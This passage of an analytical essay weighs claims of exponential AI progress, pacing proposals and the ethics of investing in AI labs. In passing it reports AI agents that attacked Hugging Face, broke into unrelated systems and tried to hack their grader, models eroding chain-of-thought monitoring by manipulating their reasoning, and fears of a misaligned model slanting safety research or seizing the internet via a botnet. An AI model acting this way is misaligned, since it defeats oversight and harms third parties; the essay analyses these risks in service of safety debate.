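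Smaller tests of judgement lead to a similar conclusion. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and METR's own researchers found none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes two case studies in which agents worked on unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Hong tried six models on real work from Epoch's office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

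METR rated the best designs as "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above" it. These grades show that models have improved, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from them.

Recent results in mathematics are the best reply to the objection. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The conjecture, about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. In October OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*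 (October 2026).

These results show that AI can solve problems that are neither short nor routine, and for which nobody had a method. Generations of excellent mathematicians had failed to find one for the first problem. But both problems allow rigorous checking, because a computer can verify every step of a formal proof. People also chose the problems, and Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until Claude overtook him near the end. The proofs therefore show how far AI can get when it can test its own work, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it can decide what is worth working on.

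AI researchers can measure within days whether a change makes a model train faster or score higher, but they may need a year to learn whether they chose the right research direction. If most of the work can be measured within days, the chasm that Kapoor and his colleagues describe would do little to slow recursive self-improvement, leaving less time for safety work.

### What the data support

One claim of exponential growth is well founded. The length of checkable software tasks that frontier models complete half the time has been doubling at fairly regular intervals since 2019. The doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about four, so growth over the whole period has been faster than exponential. But a single speed-up around 2024 explains this about as well as a doubling time that is still shrinking, and only a still-shrinking doubling time would suggest that AI progress is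 speeding up further progress. METR's work at Anthropic makes this feedback more likely than it seemed a year ago, though the evidence comes from one company and most of the key parts are blacked out.

No measurement could establish that AI capability in general is growing exponentially, because general capability has no unit that can double. Researchers could in principle test claims about AI's usefulness at open-ended work by timing people and models on the same messy jobs over several years. The early figures from OpenAI and Google show far shorter time horizons than METR's and cover too little time to reveal a trend.

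If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from a working week to a working year in about 20 months, by the summer of 2028. It would still be the length of task that AI completes only half the time, measured on tasks that a program can grade.

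## The argument that faster progress leaves less time for safety work

AI capabilities could grow exponentially and still leave plenty of time for safety work, for instance if each doubling took ten years. Amodei nonetheless treats the growth itself as a reason to slow down, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning sign"* (2026). To judge whether he is right, we have to compare how long AI needs to become dangerous with how long people need to prepare. Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

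1. Developers will build AI systems that are capable of causing a catastrophe.
2. Preventing the catastrophe requires safety work, which takes a certain amount of calendar time.
3. Faster progress makes those systems arrive sooner without shortening the safety work by as much.
4. Therefore, the faster AI progresses, the likelier it is that dangerous systems arrive before people are ready for them.

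Suppose AI becomes dangerous once it can complete tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. Going from 10-hour tasks to 160-hour tasks takes four doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, the average between 2019 and 2025, the dangerous systems arrive after 28 months. If each takes four months, which is close to the recent rate, they arrive after 16. A safety programme that needs 24 months would finish four months early at the slower rate and eight months late at the faster one. It finishes in time only if each doubling takes at least six months.

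The example is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that AI becomes dangerous at 160 hours or at any other time horizon. But its starting point is realistic. The best models passed 10 hours in early 2026 and had reached about 40 by November, so two of the four doublings have already happened.

The length of the safety programme is just as uncertain. Suppose any length from 12 to 36 months is equally likely. The chance of finishing late is then one in three if the systems arrive after 28 months, and five in six if they arrive after 16. Faster progress does the most harm when the safety work would take about as long as the systems take to arrive. At either rate, a six-month programme would finish in time and a ten-year one would finish far too late. Many disputes about slowing down are really about which of these situations we are in.

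### Whether dangerous systems are coming

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects AI to start driving its own development within a few years. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that, based on internal results, he strongly expects that progress could continue at its present speed until then, with further jumps in capability at least as large as the recent ones. He published this on 6 September, two days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Sounds the Alarm on AI* (2026), Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, shared Pachocki's concerns but asked OpenAI to release far more of the evidence behind them. Without that evidence, outsiders cannot check the internal results.

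Amodei gave a shorter timetable in his September essay. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did little damage, but they sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that was more capable but no better aligned could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet. He thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars and would grow as AI improved. This is an expert's judgement rather than a calculation, but it will be easy to check because the 12 months end in September 2027.

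One objection to the first premise is that AI has improved fastest on tasks a computer can check, and may be much further from the judgement that a catastrophe would require. The objection is weak for cyberattacks, since a computer can easily check whether a break-in has worked. Pachocki also points out that an AI doesn't have to match people at everything to be dangerous, only surpass them at enough things. But killing half of humanity would presumably take more than hacking. It might take work with real pathogens, or a plan that an AI could keep hidden for months, and we can tell very little from the capability data about when AI will manage either. The first premise is therefore well supported for very expensive cyberattacks and much less certain for the deaths of billions.

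### Safety work that is hard to hurry

Safety work includes some very different jobs, and a company can speed up some of them far more than others.

Passing laws is probably the slowest part of safety work. Amodei notes that AI went in only four years from barely writing a sensible line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies. The European Union took almost as long to pass a single law, the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and which came into force in August 2024, with most of its obligations still to follow. In those 39 months, a time horizon that doubles every seven months would grow about 48-fold, and one that doubles every four months would grow more than 800-fold. AI can draft a bill in minutes, but politicians still have to agree on it, and few voters would want AI to make that decision.

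Outside evaluation is faster, but still slow compared with how quickly models improve. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, long enough for a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months to grow by about 60%. Evaluators also have to learn how a company builds its models before they can tell whether it builds them safely, and few people outside AI companies know this.

Securing a model's weights involves software, people and buildings. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model without its developer's safeguards. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure weights and improve alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). AI can do some of this work. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Anthropic has found and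 fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, many of them found by its models. The company has also moved its most sensitive models to restricted computing clusters, but vetting the people who can enter them takes about as long as it did before AI.

Some failures appear only when many agents work together or when people use a model for a long time, and a company can't observe a year of use in a month, even if it runs a thousand tests at once. Pachocki explains why developers can't find all these failures in advance. They reward a model for good behaviour in the situations they have thought of, then have to hope that it also behaves well in situations nobody thought of. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but broke into systems that had nothing to do with their task. Developers can also try to instil good values through the text a model learns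 from. According to Pachocki, hard training towards difficult goals can undo this, because the model learns to adapt its well-meaning reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

Nobody knows how long alignment research will take. Alignment researchers at Anthropic wrote in 2025 that solving the problem definitively "could easily take many years". They thought it unlikely that the field would understand alignment well enough in time, and even less likely that it would know if it had. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* asks whether the field needs 10 to 30 years of serial research, in which each step depends on the result of the one before. Hiring more people does little to speed up such work. If it takes 10 years, the difference between seven-month and four-month doublings hardly matters, because even the 28 months available at the slower pace would be far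 too short.

Amodei believes that much less would do. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers work and what society requires of them, so building AI is not like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and the complaint seems fair. To justify slowing down without stopping, Amodei needs to show that two more years of careful work would be enough for systems smarter than the people checking them, which doesn't follow from the fact that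 such work reduces the risks of today's models.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks Amodei should stop rather than slow down. He compares the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, knowing that the Grand Canyon is somewhere near. Slowing to 50 km/h gives the driver a little longer but does not make the trip safe. Slowing AI development is sensible if evaluators can see danger coming a few months ahead, but otherwise it mostly postpones the disaster.

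OpenAI's ability to see how its models reason seems to be getting worse. Its main method for catching misaligned behaviour is chain-of-thought monitoring, reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish this reasoning in training, so the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki reports that the company can rely on the method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down.

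The worked example was too optimistic in assuming that safety work stays finished. Methods that worked on one generation of models can fail on the next, so faster progress may make the safety work take longer as well as shorten the time available for it. Pachocki doubts that progress in alignment will "sufficiently outstrip" progress in general intelligence, which suggests that alignment merely keeping pace may not be enough for him.

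### The size of the field

Few people work on AI safety. A rough count in 2025 found about 1,100 full-time equivalents worldwide, 600 in technical research and 500 in other work such as policy. The comparable figure for 2022 was about 400, so the field has grown by some 40% a year, doubling about every two years. Headcount measures effort and a time horizon measures results, so the two growth rates aren't directly comparable, but the safety field's growth clearly hasn't matched that of the models.

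The companies employ only part of this small workforce. In March, Olson (2026) estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. She called the investment in safety roles "a rounding error" compared with spending on more powerful systems.

Anthropic has since changed the ratio a little. According to Parekh, by the end of November it had moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and over 100 more were moving, including some of its most senior capability leads. A hundred people is a sixth of the whole technical safety field in 2025. They will need time to become good at their new jobs, but their transfer should help both by adding people to safety work and by taking them off work that makes models more capable.

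Philanthropic spending on AI safety was very roughly $100 million in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion that year on computing power for research and training. The comparison is old and leaves out what companies spend on safety in-house, which they seldom publish in comparable form. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superhuman AI, but it disbanded the team responsible less than a year later. Amodei says that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, but he doesn't give a number.

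Even a company that wanted to publish a safety budget would have trouble drawing one up, because some research could reasonably be counted as either safety or product development. Pachocki gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers train it to give better ones. Researchers developed it partly as an alignment method, but it also turned language models into assistants that millions of people would pay for.

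### Letting AI do the safety research

If AI can speed up research, it can speed up safety research too, so the third premise might be false. OpenAI is counting on this. According to Pachocki, its first priority is to build an automated AI researcher, work with it on alignment and find ways to keep people involved as AI improves itself. AI agents can already write the code for safety experiments, look for security flaws and read far more records of model behaviour than people could.

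How much this helps depends on how much of the work AI can't speed up. Suppose half of the 24-month programme consists of passing laws, construction and waiting for failures to appear, and AI triples the speed of the other half. The total falls from 24 months to 16, just in time for systems that arrive after 16 months. But AI also speeds up capability research. If the doubling time falls from four months to three, the systems arrive after 12 months, and the programme finishes on time only if AI does its half of the work instantly.

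| Safety programme | Months needed | Systems arrive after 28 months | After 16 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 24 | 4 months early | 8 months late | 12 months late |
| AI triples the speed of half the work | 16 | 12 months early | On time | 4 months late |
| AI does half the work instantly | 12 | 16 months early | 4 months early | On time |
| Ten years of research that nobody can hurry | 120 | 92 months late | 104 months late | 108 months late |

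Computer engineers call this pattern Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part took. Capability research has slow parts too, such as building data centres and running large experiments. These have evidently not held capability research back much so far, since METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for safety research.

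Using AI models for alignment research also raises a problem of trust. A model that does this research helps decide how its successors will behave, and if it is misaligned itself, it might do the work badly or slant the results. It could also just be overconfident, like the two models that overstated their results in Epoch AI's test. People can catch an exaggerated performance figure by rerunning the experiment, but they have no such test for an argument that a system smarter than they are will remain honest once it can detect that nobody is monitoring it.

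Pachocki writes in his essay that the field has no satisfactory theory of how AI generalises, and that it is unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. But people would need such a theory to judge whether the more powerful AI was trustworthy enough to help. Researchers can partly get around this problem by having an older model that they understand better check a newer one's work, and by asking for results that people can test for themselves. Both kinds of checking use up some of the time that AI saves.

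Gina Neff, who heads the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge, objected that OpenAI was proposing internal AI agents in place of guardrails, regulation or independent assurance, Tech Times UK reported. Pachocki's essay does also call for mandatory safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce. Still, Neff is right that a company's own AI can't provide the independence of an outside check.

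A better way to keep AI-assisted safety research ahead would be to give safety researchers new models before capability researchers get them. Companies can choose what their models work on. Pachocki says OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but gives priority to self-improvement and automated alignment research. In November Amodei proposed a law that would give safety research a head start through a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which no company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. He wants to keep companies away from the far end of recursive self-improvement, which he regards as a spectrum from AI that makes chips run calculations more efficiently to AI that builds its own successor without any human understanding how.

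Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Häggström calculates that it would gain 84 days over six generations of models. The same calculation for the proposed law gives 12 to 18 months, which falls within the extra year or two that Amodei said would greatly reduce the risk. Both figures are upper limits because they assume that capabilities stand still during each wait, when in fact people and older models would continue the research. The law would also need a workable line between safety and capability research, but one method can belong to both, as human feedback showed.

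### Waiting for models worth studying

If safety methods can only be developed on strong models, slowing down too early wastes the time it gains. Amodei used to hold roughly this view. In his September essay, he wrote that the problem with the pause requested in the March 2023 open letter was that nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He argued that the models of that period couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive anyone in a significant way, and that studying alignment on them was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He called today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" by comparison. Pachocki's history of the field supports him on this point, since chain-of-thought monitoring was impossible before models reasoned in writing.

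This is only half convincing as an account of 2023, because the bacteria comparison applies only to research on the models themselves. Governments could have written laws, evaluators could have trained their staff and companies could have secured their data centres without waiting for stronger models. All of this work is slow, and they would now be glad to have finished it, though a pause would not have guaranteed that they did it.

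At present, the argument supports slowing down rather than speeding up. Suppose a safety method only becomes possible on models with an 80-hour horizon, and the danger begins at 160 hours. Researchers then have one doubling of the horizon to develop it, which takes seven months at the older rate and four at the newer one. The more safety research depends on nearly dangerous models, the more of it has to happen in this last interval, and the more useful each extra month there becomes. Someone could consistently have opposed a pause in 2023 and want one now.

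A company that wants to continue can always say that real safety research is about to begin, because the next model will always be more informative than the current one. Amodei answers that current models already show the behaviour researchers need to study, and the attack on Hugging Face makes it hard to disagree.

### Slow adoption

The gap between what AI can do in a laboratory and what people use it for also provides time. Companies take years to reorganise around a new technology, and hospitals and courts take longer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect the speed of AI's effects on the world to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. If they are right, a model that could replace half of all office workers would not do so in the year it appeared, and governments would have time to respond.

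Slow adoption is a good reason to be less frightened of sudden mass unemployment, but it is much less reassuring about the dangers investors warn of. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing at OpenAI, so the attack didn't depend on customers adopting them. Recursive self-improvement also begins inside the companies that build the models, whose employees take up new AI sooner than anyone. Criminals can also start using a new model without going through corporate purchasing. Slow adoption might even do harm, if hospitals and power companies take years to install AI-assisted defences while attackers use the newest model they can get.

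Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against dangerous AI. He reasons that other people will build such AI, and that the world will need powerful, aligned AI to secure its infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection. He says there is now only a short time to use the best available models to secure critical systems.

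His point about the window supports giving defenders existing models, as Anthropic did when it used its own to look for security issues. It doesn't by itself require a new model every few months. Defenders would need stronger models if attackers were about to get them, which depends on how far behind the rivals are. Pachocki himself warns against using defence as an excuse for recklessness. He concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue scaling at maximum speed "for much longer", and hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry shares safety standards.

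### Rivals and the cost of delay

In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI's benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He writes that he and his colleagues would stop if they no longer believed this. But he also wants to slow down, and a slowdown raises the same worry about rivals to a lesser degree.

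This worry is more serious when the lead is small. Amodei wrote, in a remark Lotz quotes, that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Parekh, he also wrote that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A single company could therefore slow down by a few months before an American competitor overtook it, and all the American companies together could slow down by up to a year before China caught up. Neither delay reaches the upper end of the "extra year or two" in the September essay. To gain two years without losing the lead, the United States would need either an agreement with China or chip export controls strict enough to widen the gap, and Amodei asks for both.

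Mowshowitz agrees with him that America has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. On these figures, the advantage is large enough for precautions that take weeks or months. It is doubtful that it is large enough for a pause of several years, which people who think safety work needs 10 years of serial research would need.

Several proposals try to address the problem of rivals. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, from the research group Forethought, suggests that each laboratory work out how fast it can safely advance and commit to going no faster. The commitment would lapse if it made the laboratory fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. The exception is understandable, but every laboratory tends to think its competitors are less cautious, so much depends on who decides what has been demonstrated.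 AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction may build AI above a specified level of capability. The project used to put international agreement first but now thinks it may be better to start with American regulation. A law binds all domestic competitors at once, so none of them has to trust the others.

Häggström rejects such conditions. He holds that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do, and he sides with a position that its supporters call SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"). The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against SURA, while Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, have defended it.

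If one company stopped, the direct gain would be small, because a rival a few months behind would soon reach the same capabilities. The indirect effects could be larger, and could help or hurt safety. Amodei admits that a leading company also accelerates the field, so the others would have less reason to hurry if it stopped. But he thinks a leader can also raise other companies' safety standards. He says that when recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some safety practice, those companies soon become interested in it. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's example makes others race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place, which Amodei concedes in a footnote. Nobody has measured either effect, though the case for Anthropic's whole strategy depends on which is larger.

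Delay can do harm even without rivals. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could help to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths. The proposition that divided Jones's conference was about the deaths of some four billion people, so a year's delay would prevent as many expected deaths as it causes if it lowered the probability of that outcome by 0.75 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should therefore accept the delay if it removes even a tenth of that risk, while someone who puts it at 1% should refuse unless it removes three-quarters. This calculation leaves out future generations, who would give a further reason for caution, and it assumes that a slower AI industry delays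 cures by the same amount, although clinical trials also take years.

Some people who want fast progress think caution may not slow it down. The subtitle of Rao's *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) adapts a military saying: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Accidents do cause delays. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their tests after the summer's incidents, and a botnet of the kind Amodei fears would probably bring much harsher restrictions than anything he has proposed.

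In June, Anthropic said that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI so that society and alignment research could keep up (quoted in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, 2026). Someone would have to decide whether to use that option. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI's risks worse, but he doesn't want the industry to regulate itself, least of all under the guidance of Amodei, whose company is winning the race. The argument's premises can show that AI is moving too fast for safety work to keep up, but someone can accept all of them without wanting Amodei to choose the speed.

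## Whether it is consistent to fear AI and fund it

People often reply to investor warnings that anyone who believed them would sell. *Saturday Night Live* made this complaint into a sketch in September 2026, with Jane Wickline as Dario Amodei. Speaking for all the major AI companies, she said, "We do not condone what we are doing." *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports that another of her lines, "I urge you to urge me to stop", appeared on a protest sign outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

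The complaint is either that investors can't mean what they say or that they do mean it and invest anyway, which would be worse. Some arithmetic answers most of the first accusation, but answering the second takes a moral argument.

### What a stake reveals about the fear of extinction

Suppose an investor has $100 and can either hold cash or buy a stake in an AI company. If AI goes well, the stake triples. If AI kills everyone, the stake is worthless, but so is the cash, because nobody is left to spend it. If p is the probability of extinction, the expected values are

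AI stake: (1 − p) × $300

Cash: (1 − p) × $100

The stake is worth three times as much as the cash at every value of p below 100%.

| Probability of extinction | Expected value of the stake | Expected value of cash |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $297 | $99 |
| 10% | $270 | $90 |
| 50% | $150 | $50 |
| 90% | $30 | $10 |

Even a risk-averse investor would choose the stake, because the cash isn't worth more in any outcome. Investors would make that choice whether they thought extinction very likely or absurd, so owning AI shares is very weak evidence of how likely someone thinks extinction is. Share prices are uninformative about extinction for the same reason.

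The calculation assumes that AI companies do well whenever people survive. Consider a pessimist who gives AI an 80% chance of killing everyone, an 18% chance of provoking a government shutdown that cuts the stake to $20, and a 2% chance of going well. If she survives, her stake will be worth $48 on average and her cash will be worth $100, so she should hold cash. Investing in AI therefore suggests that the investor believes the AI business will probably survive if humanity does.

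The result also changes for catastrophes that people survive. Suppose AI causes a disaster, governments close the companies responsible, and their shares become worthless while cash keeps its value. If the probability of this is q, the stake is worth (1 − q) × $300 on average and the cash is worth $100, so the stake is better only if q is below two-thirds. A cautious investor would also limit the stake's size. Under the Kelly criterion, a rule for maximizing long-run growth of wealth, the share of wealth to put into this stake is 1 − 1.5q, which is 85% if q is 10% and 25% if q is 50%. Someone with nearly all their wealth in AI probably doesn't expect a disaster of this kind.

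Jones warned of a 10% chance that half of humanity dies. If he is as likely to die as anyone else, he has a 5% chance of being killed and a 5% chance of surviving with worthless shares. The stake is still worth about 2.8 times as much to him as cash, so his purchases are consistent with his fears, though he has more reason to hold back than someone who worries only about extinction.

Instead of investing or holding cash, an investor could spend the money now. He would then have the benefit whatever happens later, so tripling the money is worth the wait only if the chance of extinction in the meantime is below two-thirds. If the money would grow by only half, the limit is one-third. A billionaire can hardly spend enough on himself for this to matter, but it matters a great deal if he means to fund safety work, which has to happen before the danger arrives.

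A commenter in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, an online discussion of whether a safety-minded AI company does more harm than good, argues that the company's staff seem to be really trying to help humanity survive. An extra dollar would be no use to them, the commenter reasons, if misaligned AI killed them too. But selfishness could explain their behaviour equally well. Suppose an investment earns somebody $1 billion and raises the probability of extinction by one in a million. Many people accept about that risk of death when they drive 250 miles, for much less than $1 billion, so the investment is rational for the investor. It could still be a terrible thing to do, because the same risk falls on eight billion other people. It would kill 8,000 of them on average, and they get none of the money.

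### Whether the money would have come anyway

Jaan Tallinn often hears that someone so worried about AI shouldn't invest in it. In a 2025 forum exchange, he described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He thought his critics were usually wrong to imply that without his money AI would not happen, or would happen much more slowly. He argued that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and that without him venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start, perhaps on better terms for the company.

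His argument is much easier to accept for recent investments than for early ones. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026 and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The total is over 800 times the round Tallinn led in 2021. Investors who buy shares on the stock market usually pay the previous owner rather than the company. Their demand supports the share price, which makes it cheaper for the company to raise money and pay its staff in shares, but one buyer's contribution is tiny.

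Early backers contribute their reputation as well as their money, and a venture capitalist could have replaced only Tallinn's money. Critics in the forum debate argued that much of Anthropic's early talent joined because people known for caring about safety seemed to endorse the company. Tallinn found it plausible that such investors had helped with recruitment, but he wasn't sure. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that most of the early employees came from the AI safety community, so an endorsement from that community could well have mattered.

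Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose proposal for digital money preceded Bitcoin, turned down the same opportunity, an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first round, which valued the company at $1 billion. He did so because he did not want to add to the risk of extinction or signal that another AI laboratory was a good idea. He suspected that Anthropic had invited people from the safety community partly to gain their implicit approval. Investors like him would have had no votes, because the manager of a separate legal entity holding their shares would vote on their behalf. He also worried that owning shares would bias him in the company's favour. By late November 2026 Anthropic was worth about $1 trillion, so the shares he refused had risen up to a thousandfold, before accounting for dilution from later share issues.

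Dai's refusal led Tallinn to concede that the criticism of his policy is fair from the point of view of functional decision theory (FDT). An investor reasoning about consequences in the ordinary way asks what will happen if he alone buys or declines, whereas one using FDT chooses as though he were also deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. Tallinn later explained that he uses the term loosely, for thinking about policies and how they would apply to people like him. He noted that his policy is correlated with those of Dustin Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute.

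Twenty safety-minded investors might each consider putting $5 million into a new AI company whose founders could easily replace any one of them. Each could truthfully say that refusing would change nothing. But if all 20 invested for that reason, they would supply $100 million and a great deal of credibility. If they all refused, the company might start later or attract weaker staff.

Dai himself did not use this argument. He said he was too confused about how to apply such theories in practice, and suspected that human decisions are hardly correlated in the required sense, because people differ in their attitudes to risk, money and ethics. He based his own refusal on common-sense morality and ordinary game theory. The example of the 20 investors doesn't depend on FDT either, since most people already accept that members of a group can share responsibility for what they do together.

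Whether anyone could have replaced the whole group matters more. If Tallinn's claim about venture capital is correct, it applies to all 20 investors together as well as to each one, so correlation hardly affects the argument about money. Correlation does make the argument about endorsement much stronger. Venture capitalists had plenty of money in 2021, but they could not have persuaded a worried researcher that Anthropic was different if every well-known person in AI safety had refused to back it.

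### A careful company among careless ones

Tallinn thought it mattered who invested. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, an interview from April 2023, he said he had wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". He had the impression that Anthropic's founders did not want venture capitalists' desire for profit to shape their early strategy. If so, his investment may have made the company more careful, even if Anthropic would have existed without it.

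Anthropic defends itself in a similar way, arguing that its example raises other companies' standards. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had sought to create "a race to the top on safety".

Whether a careful company reduces the risk of catastrophe depends on whether it replaces a careless one or operates alongside it. Suppose a careless company has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one has a 5% chance. If the careful company replaces the careless one, the risk falls to 5%. If both operate and their risks are independent, the total rises to about 19%. To bring the total back to 15%, the careful company's example would have to cut the careless company's risk to about 10.5%. Anthropic joined a field that already included OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and neither left. Tallinn saw the problem at the time. He told Semafor that a safety-focused company was great, but "on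 the other hand, this is proliferation."

Tallinn still considered Anthropic by far the most safety-conscious laboratory he had seen, and said it had delayed its chatbot, Claude, to deal with safety concerns. Many people who once agreed with him have changed their minds. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Nobel and Turing prize winners signed a statement against Anthropic just before its shares began trading. Beff Jezos, who champions faster AI development, also signed it, so the signatories probably didn't all have the same complaint. The statement is better evidence that Anthropic has lost its special reputation for safety than that it is riskier than its rivals.

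Being more careful than other companies may also not be enough. *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls even the more cautious companies reckless. It argues that no team could build superintelligence with anything like modern methods and avoid a catastrophe. If that is true, the careful company in the example is as risky as the careless one, and funding it only adds a competitor. Amodei disagrees. At the Nasdaq opening he said there was a "gigantic difference" between paying little attention to safety and being obsessed with it.

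His company's caution looks modest in an interview he gave CNBC that day. He compared AI's help in building new models to a device that lets a driver go 200 miles per hour instead of 60. Anthropic's pacing, he said, meant driving at perhaps 90 and using the rest of the gain to build the model properly. At 90, the driver would still be going 50% faster than before.

### Influence and silence

Investors can also argue that shareholders have influence that outside critics lack. Tallinn tried this for over a decade, then told Semafor that "Plan A failed." He had put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups and sat on DeepMind's board. At Anthropic, he argued for giving a board seat to Luke Muehlhauser, a safety researcher he trusted, instead of taking one himself. Neither Anthropic nor the other laboratories he had funded signed the pause letter of March 2023. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder,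 said the company has a policy of not signing petitions.

Tallinn may have had effects he couldn't see, since a board member can win small arguments that never become public. But an investor who claims influence should be able to name a decision they changed, and the example Tallinn gave was a decision that went against him.

As a board observer without a vote, Moskovitz had a closer view of Anthropic. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes his statement to *The New York Times*: "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing." He added that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and everyone else at the frontier should slow down. His appeal through a newspaper suggests that five years as one of Anthropic's earliest backers had not given him much influence.

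Owning shares may also influence the investor. Participants in the forum debate told Tallinn that buying shares looks like approval and makes later criticism socially harder. Founders usually expect some loyalty, even if they don't ask for it, and may exclude a critic from the next funding round. The investor also loses money if he persuades a government to restrict the company. One participant suggested that Tallinn publish his concerns about a start-up before investing, so that engineers thinking of joining would know what to watch for. Tallinn said the fear of signalling approval had made him hesitate in 2021, but that he couldn't see that the world would obviously be better if he had declined.

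Tallinn is also the best counterexample to the idea that investing in AI keeps people quiet about its risks. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 6 December 2026) reports a BBC interview in which he said he expected "extinction in the next few years" if AI doesn't stay under human control. He said that AI is helping to build more AI and that "that process needs to stop". He wants a moratorium on training but would let people go on using current models. He even praised the Trump administration for stopping the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models, though that decision was probably bad for the value of his shares.

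Tallinn and Moskovitz are unusual investors, though. Both were rich before Anthropic existed, and neither depends on an invitation to the next funding round. Early in 2025 Moskovitz and his wife moved their stake to a nonprofit so that they wouldn't personally profit from selling it. Investors who kept quiet to protect their holdings would leave no public record, so we can't tell from two who spoke out how many others did that.

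### Spending the profits on safety

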